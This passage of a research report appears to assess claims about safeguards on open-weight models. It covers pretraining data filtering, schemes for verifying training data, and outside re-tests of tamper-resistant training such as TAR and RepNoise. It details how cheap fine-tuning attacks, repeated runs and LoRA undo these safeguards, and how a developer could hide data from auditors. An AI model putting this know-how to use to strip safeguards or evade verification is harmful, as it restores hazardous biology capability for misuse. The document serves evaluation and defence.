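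| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Fine-tuning on human-infecting viruses greatly improved the model's performance on genomes in the training set but only slightly on new ones, so much of the improvement seems specific to the genomes it saw. The control version, fine-tuned on bacteriophages, showed more than a third of the small gain on new genomes, and the remaining difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

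The second test was closer to a real misuse concern. Black and colleagues tested whether the models could predict which mutations in the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein would help the virus escape the immune system. None of the models had been trained on a SARS-CoV-2 genome. The released version and the bacteriophage version did no better than guessing, while the version fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses scored an AUC of 0.59. EVEscape, a specialised tool for this task, scored 0.8.

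This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning taught Evo 2 something useful about an unseen virus, since the control rules out further training on viral DNA in general as the explanation. It doesn't show how much of the filter's effect the researchers undid because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, we do not know how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering. Fine-tuning restored almost all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing if that model would have scored 0.60, but little more than a third of it if the score would have been 0.75. EVEscape cannot stand in for the unfiltered model, because it was designed for this task and uses other kinds of information.

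Black and colleagues also tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences, and shortening the model's input may have weakened its performance. They used one set of genomes, so their results do not show how recovery depends on the amount of data. For safety reasons, they redacted parts of the method and shared the code only on request, which makes the test harder for a rater to repeat.

Black and colleagues conclude that leaving out data is unlikely to be a fully robust safeguard. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly describes filters on biological models as a way to slow or deter misuse rather than block it. It also discusses how language models can help people remove such safeguards. If they can, lack of skill will become less of a barrier to this kind of attack, both for raters and for people who intend harm.

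### Making the filtering itself checkable

Nobody can confirm from the weights that a developer filtered its data, so a developer that wants credit for filtering has to provide more evidence. The simplest option is to publish the training data and the filter's code. The Allen Institute for AI has been this open with OLMo, a current model family. OLMo's training data, training order and intermediate versions are public, and Casper and colleagues list its dataset, Dolma, among those whose creators released their curation pipelines. If the institute said that it had removed certain virology papers, a rater could search the data for them.

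Publication takes little computing power, but it exposes a developer to copyright claims and reveals its methods to competitors. People could also run a published filter on other data to collect the documents it was designed to remove. No technical obstacle prevents a frontier developer from publishing, but Wang and colleagues name Llama and Qwen as model families released without the information their test needs.

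A published dataset also does not prove that the developer used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, describes a developer that first trains on privately scraped material and then on the approved data. The model would still have learned from the scraped material, even though the published dataset was clean.

**Confidential audits.** A developer that cannot publish its data could show it to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor could read the filter's code, search the corpus, sample what the filter removed and question the engineers. This would take staff time and legal work but far less computing power than training, so it could work for the largest models. Such evidence can be persuasive. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case about training on books, the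 court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

An audit covers only the files the developer hands over. A dishonest developer could show the auditor a cleaner corpus than the one it used, or leave out a later stage of training, so the auditor needs some way to connect the files to the released weights.

**Proof of training data.** *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check which data produced a model's weights. The developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in order, the code and settings, and the weights saved at intervals. The verifier then reruns a few segments of the training between saved weights and checks whether the results match, since rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training.

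For the rest, Choi and colleagues use a test that needs less computation. They found that a model predicts its training examples unusually well just after seeing them, and that this advantage then fades. If the training transcript is accurate, the advantage for each batch of data should be greatest in the first version of the model saved after training on that batch. The developer must also set the starting weights and the order of the data by a procedure it cannot manipulate, which blocks the known ways of forging a transcript.

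The checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and the memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models. That is encouraging for still larger models, but it does not show that the checks work at frontier scale. The researchers call their methods heuristic and do not claim that they are provably secure.

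These checks are particularly weak for claims about filtering. The memorisation test can reveal that a developer skipped data it claims to have used, but verifying a filtering claim requires showing that the developer used nothing beyond the data it listed. Rerunning a segment can reveal extra data, but only in that segment. If a developer hid virology papers in five of a transcript's 1,000 segments, a verifier who reran ten at random would have about a 5 percent chance of picking an altered one. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points, and even a few documents about pathogens may matter a great deal.

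Their scheme also requires the developer to trust the verifier with its data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to avoid this. The verifier receives only hashes, short digital fingerprints that would change if anyone altered the files. The checks run on a closed computer cluster, and the developer can first confirm that it has no outside connection or permanent storage. The verifier learns whether the transcript passes without seeing what is in it.

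Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace trust in the verifier. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data. For example, a rater might ask how many documents contain certain terms, and the developer could prove the answer without showing any documents.

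This currently takes too long for frontier models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 150,000 steps would take more than four years to prove. Their own system therefore leaves out the training process and proves how a fixed set of weights performs on questions that the auditor chooses afterwards. The main calculations take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This could be useful for closed models, but it adds little for open-weight models, because anyone can already run the questions on the public weights and the proof doesn't cover the training data.

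Even an affordable proof of training would cover only what the auditor asked about. If the auditor asked whether the training data contained certain keywords, a truthful answer would not reveal translations or paraphrases of the same material that lacked those keywords.

With **hardware attestation**, a chip used to train the model can sign a record of the program it ran and the hashes of the input data and output weights, using a secret key from its manufacturer. A chain of these records from random starting weights to the released model would show that the developer used a particular dataset, without the verifier having to rerun any training. Someone would still have to inspect the dataset, because a document's subject can't be determined from its hash.

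The developer would need suitable chips and software from the start of the run, and the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its keys. No one has yet shown that this can work for months of training on tens of thousands of chips. A developer could also evade the check by doing some of the training on other machines, unless the records cover every step up to the released weights.

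Most of these schemes require the developer to fix the order of its data, save intermediate versions or set up attestation before or during training. It cannot add a trustworthy record afterwards. For most models that are already public, the developer's realistic choices are to publish the training data or let an auditor see it, if it has kept the data.

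## How well does data filtering hold up under fine-tuning?

Filtering makes dangerous knowledge harder to restore than most safeguards added after pretraining do, but fine-tuning can still restore it. Every time researchers tried to fine-tune a filtered model to match an unfiltered one, they succeeded using little compute. The amount of fine-tuning needed varied widely with the topic, the quality of the filter and how recovery was tested.

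### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues described their biology filter step by step. They began with about 15,000 scientific papers that specialists had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper and checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

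A program then searched every document in the pretraining data for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the data without further checks. In the strict version of the filter, the researchers discarded the rest. In the gentler version, they passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model they had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled texts to recognize hazardous biology.

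The classifier scores each document, and the developer discards those that score above a cut-off. In the last stage of pretraining, one cut-off removed about 5 percent of the documents and a more lenient one removed about 2 percent. The researchers replaced the discarded documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model would still see a similar amount of science.

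A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it removes that are hazardous. If one million of the 100 million documents in a collection are hazardous, a filter with 95 percent recall catches 950,000 of them and leaves 50,000 in the training data. If its precision is 50 percent, it also discards 950,000 harmless documents.

Those 50,000 documents are about twice as many as the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues later used to attack their own models. The model would probably learn less from them because they would be scattered among 98 million others, but a developer could not say that the model had never seen the material.

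On labelled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98 percent. Its precision was 58 percent on material from the specialists' collections and 44 percent when the test also included web pages. The recall figure may be too high for the web as a whole. The researchers took the web pages from documents the list had already flagged, so the test could not count hazardous web pages that the list missed.

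### Experiments with language models

A filter sometimes has little effect even before anyone attacks the model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared models pretrained from scratch with and without a filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The team did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, so the study offers no evidence on durability.

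A classifier's test scores can be a poor guide to how well it filters pretraining data. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of prohibited content, did best. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous test than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

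O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They excluded 405 test questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 43 to 35 percent. In a harder format, where the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36 to 24 percent, no better than guessing. The average score on general tests fell by less than one point.

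The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The longest attack in the comparable earlier work they surveyed lasted 3,000 steps. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models.

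An attack of this size is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and suggest that good training data may be the real obstacle. They note that the biology test and its collections of papers belong to a project that cost more than $200,000. But that sum also paid for writing test questions, so it overstates the cost of gathering papers.

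### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, since a page about hydroponic farming may have only one sentence on foodborne disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore used a classifier to mark individual tokens. The model either saw the marked tokens without being trained to predict them, or saw a placeholder instead. The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

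At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

Fine-tuning made these differences much smaller. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, and used a model that had undergone unlearning for comparison. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one, and the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many. A filter can therefore have a much larger effect on the model at release than on the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs.

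Document filtering did better in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with biology removed. The filtered versions needed 85 to 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model at predicting biology text, compared with 13 million for an unlearned model. That ratio of about seven falls between those found by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford. These studies used different models, topics and tests of recovery, so a rater should not expect any one ratio to hold for a new model.

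### Adding suppression to the filter

Filtering withholds text on a subject but does nothing else to stop the model from learning it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained the model against some of the discarded text. They removed the most medical 20 percent of their training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the remainder, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical documents.

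The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens and the one with suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Suppression reduced general performance only slightly, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology, a neighbouring subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

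The absolute amounts of text are small. The papers used in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues averaged roughly 6,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested failed within their attack budget.

O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into a filtered model's training data and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the model's scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because they made it familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

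### Filtered protein models

Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the withheld viral proteins. The widest filter had removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Restoring the three-billion-parameter model to the unfiltered model's level at predicting viral sequences cost $47 to $79 in computing. An attacker would have little trouble finding the data, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

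The table compares the amount of fine-tuning with the amount of pretraining in three of these studies. The percentages are rough calculations from the published figures.

| Model and material removed | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, hazardous biology | Multiple-choice questions | 305 million (full length of the attack) | 0.06% |
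| 1 billion parameters, medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| 1 billion parameters, medicine, with suppression | Predicting medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% |

The different tests probably explain part of this range. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas answering a biology question requires knowing a particular fact. The low figures for medicine may therefore understate how much training it takes to restore usable knowledge. In all four cases, though, the attacker needs less than half a percent of the original training.

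### Where filtering helps less

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about published abstracts when the abstracts were in the prompt. A further safeguard added after pretraining made the models worse at this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers argue that a search tool that finds dangerous material would also help a person working without the model. This argument is reasonable for a weak model, but less so for one that can explain a difficult paper and connect it with others.

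Even rare errors can make a filter much less effective. In a small experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. When they deliberately let a few through, the filter lost much of its effect. Rathi and Radford added random mistakes to their classifier's labels and found that a small increase in errors also weakened their filter considerably. They could compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but stricter filtering also weakened the model's other abilities.

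Fine-tuning on permitted data can also restore some of the ability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its score for predictions about mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This closed 63 percent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so part of the filter's effect remained. More encouragingly, models that had not seen a particular viral family did not readily learn to predict its proteins from those of other families.

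Filtering is harder to apply where harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Casper and colleagues regard its use in cybersecurity as an open question, because offensive hacking and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything about software vulnerabilities would also make its model worse at repairing them. Their review also suggests that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics within them.

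Filtering has also shown weak results for behaviour that requires little specialist knowledge, such as writing insults. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that included filtering out harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues later fine-tuned two of the paper's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers. The filtered model resisted this fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to manipulate by placing examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

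O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not from adopting a general way of responding. A model can produce a toxic answer from ordinary words that no filter would remove. Their explanation fits the results so far, although the toxicity experiments used fairly small models.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

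Filtering's effect at release seems to grow with model size. Rathi and Radford found this for both document and token filtering, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models. As Maiwald's team increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99 percent as much for non-viral proteins. Larger models learn more from their training data, so filtering out a subject lowers their performance on it more.

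The evidence on durability is less consistent. In the protein study, recovery took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs of computing (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations) in the two smallest models and between 14 and 24 in the largest. Part of the increase is because larger models do more calculation per token, but they also needed more tokens.

Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining compute. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens to recover, slightly more than a model nine times its size needed. The requirement clearly rose with size only under suppression, from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens. Plain document filtering may therefore leave a larger gap in a larger model without increasing the amount of text needed to close it.

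These trends may not continue in frontier models. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens, more than 70 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for each model. If the share of hazardous text and the filter's recall stay the same, 70 times as much hazardous text gets past the filter. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit might eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through. Halving several biology datasets made no substantial difference to gpt-oss. This is the closest evidence from a large commercial release, and it is discouraging but narrow.

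### What the details of a claim predict

A rater can judge a filtering claim much better if the developer names the topic removed. Durability under fine-tuning is more plausible when the developer removed a whole scientific field whose dangerous parts consist of specific facts. It is less plausible for cybersecurity, toxic language or a narrow topic inside a field that the model otherwise knows well. It is also less plausible when an attacker can download the missing material, as with the protein models, because the attacker then needs little besides computing time.

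High recall makes durability more likely if the developer measured it on a random sample of real pretraining text, including documents the filter let through. A score on synthetic documents is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic's failed two-step filter shows. The languages covered also matter. O'Brien and colleagues used an English-language web collection, so their recall figure is little evidence of how well a filter works on multilingual data.

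The amount of text removed helps a rater interpret the recall figure. If a developer claims to have excluded a broad field but removed hardly any text, the filter probably missed a good deal. But removing more doesn't always bring a proportionate benefit. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter models, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect on predicting viral sequences. Removing a large amount may also mean the filter was imprecise, so the developer should report how much of the discarded text was harmless.

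Published results from models with seven billion parameters are reasonable evidence about a similar model with a similar filter, but weak evidence about one with hundreds of billions of parameters. A developer of a large model can strengthen its case by training smaller filtered and unfiltered versions at several sizes, fine-tuning them all, and reporting whether the filtered knowledge gets harder to recover as the models grow. This would cost much less than a second full training run, but the released model would still be larger than any model tested.

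Without such details, a rater can predict little about durability from a developer's statement that it filtered its data. "Filtered" could describe Reflection's removal of sexual content and personal data, the Anthropic filter that slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions, or the biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

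## How often does tamper-resistant training fail under attack?

Tamper-resistant training has failed in almost every published re-test. Between December 2024 and May 2026, four teams attacked about 20 methods for protecting a finished model, and every method failed at least one test. Some safeguards failed after a single training step, while others took repeated attempts to break or survived only in models that could barely write.

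### How the methods work

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates attacks during training. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, checks how much hazardous ability the copy has regained, and adjusts the original weights so that this kind of attack would restore less of that ability. The researchers made 750 such adjustments.

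In simplified notation, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[T(A(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

A is a simulated attack drawn from a chosen set, and A(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. T is a penalty for hazardous ability in the attacked model, and E is the average over the set of attacks. R is a penalty for damage to the model before any attack. It grows if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its internal activity on that text drifts from its state before this stage of training. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts, and for biology the researchers used 4 and 1.

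The choice of T was crucial. When the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about the next token of a hazardous text worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

TAR was tested on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The original model answered 70.5 percent of the biology questions correctly, where guessing yields 25 percent. The TAR model scored 28.1 percent before any attack and averaged 35.2 percent after 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. With four other methods, the score rose back to between 61 and 66 percent after attack. Averaged across the three weapons fields, TAR lowered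 accuracy on unrelated subjects by about 11 points.

TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). In the revised version of their paper, they claim resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which trains a model until the activity in each of its layers resembles random noise when it reads a harmful question. That activity normally carries information that could help the model answer, so removing the information should leave an attacker's fine-tuning with little to build on. In the original tests, a protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Its developers cautioned that stronger attacks, with a thorough search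 for good settings, could still succeed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that small changes in the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can make the defence fail.

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduces SEAM, a training method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. SEAM trains the model until the weight changes that would improve harmful answers point in the opposite direction from those that would improve ordinary ones. An attacker who makes the model more harmful should then also make it worse at ordinary tasks. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and the protected model could still learn harmless tasks.

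Some unlearning methods train the model to predict text on the unwanted topic badly, and others scramble its internal activity on that text. These methods usually include extra training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. TAR and RepNoise overlap with unlearning methods because both begin by disrupting what the model does with hazardous material.

### Why the first results looked better

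Qi and colleagues took the protected models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had published and repeated those teams' attacks. They reproduced the original results, but small changes to the tests led to very different ones.

One problem was that an attack's success depends partly on chance. The RepNoise team's code presented the attack data in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three 1,000-step attacks on TAR, running each five times. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45 percent. In the repeated tests, the best run of each attack raised the score above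 60 percent.

An attacker can make several runs and keep the best one. If one run has a 30 percent chance of breaking a safeguard, five independent runs have an 83 percent chance of breaking it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). A defence can therefore look strong in a single test but offer little protection against an attacker who tries repeatedly.

The original tests also covered few kinds of attack. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's first evaluation, 20 were the same type of fine-tuning on the same collection of biology papers with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, and LoRA largely broke the safeguard. TAR's developers reported this result, but their headline figure averaged all 28 attacks. An average can hide such a failure. For example, if 26 attacks leave a model's score at 28 percent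 and two raise it to 65 percent, the average is about 31 percent, but anyone who picks one of the two successful attacks gets 65 percent.

Defences also tend to work best against attacks like those their developers anticipated. TAR's developers added some test attacks after finding that they broke earlier versions of the method. This is a sensible way to improve a safeguard, but it means the final test included attacks that had already shaped the design. Qi and colleagues found that attacks worked more reliably with standard training software than with the TAR team's own code. They suspect that TAR depended on making the first few steps of an attack unstable, which an attacker can avoid with ordinary techniques for stabilising training.

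The developers' most basic mistake was counting suppressed knowledge as removed. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. TAR's biology score largely recovered after fine-tuning on texts whose content its developers had meant to preserve. If the hazardous knowledge had been removed, training on other material should not have brought it back.

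Sometimes the knowledge was accessible without any fine-tuning. The first published TAR model scored about 25 percent on the biology questions in their standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 percent. TAR's developers separately found that biology texts had contaminated the data used to preserve ordinary abilities, and released a corrected model. The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8 percent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4 percent for the original Llama model.

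### Testing many methods in the same way

Two defences may not be representative, so broader comparisons are more informative. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods, including RepNoise and TAR, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added a published TAR model, for 65 in total. They ran 11 attacks on these models, five using only prompts and six tampering with the weights or internal activity. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

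Unlearning cut the biology score from 70 percent to between 24 and 32 percent in the best version from each of the eight methods. The strongest tampering attack brought seven of the eight back to between 57 and 71 percent. For six methods, a single step of fine-tuning restored more than 25 points.

TAR was the exception, with its score rising only from 28 to 36 percent. But the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model, and it often struggled with basic fluency. Che and colleagues therefore considered its resistance unremarkable. TAR's developers had pointed out that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it useless but very tamper-resistant.

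The RepNoise paper's first author, Domenic Rosati, took part in the study, so it was not entirely an outside test. His involvement makes the RepNoise result more convincing, because he had every reason to make sure the team applied the method properly. The study also included nine ready-made versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. All the safety training methods were vulnerable to tampering.

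The biology tests measure only knowledge, whereas many defences aim to preserve refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five that other researchers had protected. They ran nine tampering attacks on each model with 40 settings per attack, or roughly 7,500 trials in all. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. The researchers counted a setting only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, so that an attack could not succeed by producing a compliant but useless model.

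For every model, at least one attack brought the harmfulness score above 0.74. The protected TAR model reached 0.76, somewhat lower than the 0.88 of its unprotected counterpart. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers.

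Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences themselves, applying them to three models with the settings from the original papers. Four of the defences made almost no difference to the average harm from malicious attacks on the two models that already had safety training. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability without stopping the attacks. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower it for the other two. None of the protected models in the study had more than eight billion parameters, but in limited tests, unprotected models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones.

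Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each for 3,375 steps, which was three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on protected models. In all 72, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

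The figure of 72 out of 72 includes any increase, however small, and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, held up on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. VAA trains a model to keep refusing while its weights are slightly disturbed, with more emphasis on the safety examples it handles worst. But the protected Zephyr answered only 42.5 percent of general questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66.4 percent for the unprotected one. VAA worked much less well on the other models, and the researchers ran each attack only once per learning rate, so another run might have broken it on Zephyr too.

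This is the closest any defence came to success in the two comparisons from 2026, and VAA dates from 2025. A newer method, CTRAP, is meant to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, like SEAM. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general accuracy fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 percent, so the attacker kept most of the model's ability.

None of these four studies tested SEAM. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that SEAM and TAR are also weak against attacks that need no fine-tuning.

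### Does it help to raise the attacker's cost?

Since no safeguard survives unlimited retraining, researchers working on these defences can reasonably reply that they aim only to make tampering hard enough to deter some people. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful, even though the safe would eventually open, because it specifies the tools and the time.

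Some defences help against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its data harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every defence and setting they tried in this experiment.

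A modest defence may also protect people who fine-tune a model without wanting to remove its safeguards. One method, CRL, lowered a Llama model's average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average under malicious attacks. A rater could fairly give some credit to a developer who claimed only the benefit under harmless fine-tuning.

Tamper-resistant training has added little to a deliberate attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result they know of from tests by others is several hundred steps. Even long attacks are cheap, so repeating them adds little expense. If a run costs $30 and a defence forces the attacker to try five times, the total is $150. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, the protected models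 became more harmful during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the unprotected model needed. Filtering the pretraining data has generally delayed attackers for longer, but they can also afford to undo it.

The cost argument is even weaker for open-weight models because only one person has to remove a safeguard. That person can upload the altered weights, and everyone else can download them without any skill or training budget. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A defence that deters 99 attackers out of 100 may therefore do little if the last one shares the result. It could still delay attacks after a release, or protect against attackers who need to add specialised knowledge that nobody has shared.

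### What the failures add up to

In the table, a defence counts as successful if it kept the targeted harm low throughout the attacks in its study, however much it reduced the model's ordinary performance.

| Test | What the researchers attacked | Attack budget | Defences that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Published models from 2 methods | Five runs per attack; 1,000 steps for TAR | None |
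| Che and colleagues, unlearning | Best model from each of 8 methods | Up to 16 steps and 128 examples for fine-tuning | 1 (TAR, with severe loss of fluency) |
| Hossain and colleagues, published models | 5 protected models | Nine attacks, 40 settings each | None |
| Hossain and colleagues, own versions | 7 methods on 3 models | The same search | None |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 6 methods on 4 models | 3,375 steps at three learning rates | 1 (VAA on Zephyr, with much lower general accuracy) |

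Of 60 combinations of method and model, 2 resisted attack, and in both the model had lost much of its ordinary ability. The resulting 97 percent failure rate doesn't apply to tamper-resistant training in general, because TAR appears in four of the five rows, many of the other methods are closely related, and the studies used different tests of harm. The count also depends on the threshold for failure. TAR's partial success in *TamperBench* counts as a failure here because a harmfulness score of 0.76 is still high.

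Some defences have had little testing. Of the 15 that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, six, including SEAM, do not appear in the table. Researchers may also be more likely to publish attacks that work than attacks that fail, so defences that held up could be missing from the literature. Successful attacks could be missing too, because private attackers have no reason to announce them.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't cover the models raters score. All the protected models in these tests came from research projects and had at most eight billion parameters. No major developer is known to claim tamper-resistant training for an open-weight release, so nobody can calculate how often such claims are false. A large developer might make these methods work better with more computing power and more varied simulated attacks, but nobody has yet shown that the protection lasts.

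## How do published ratings treat these claims, and should stated practice earn credit?

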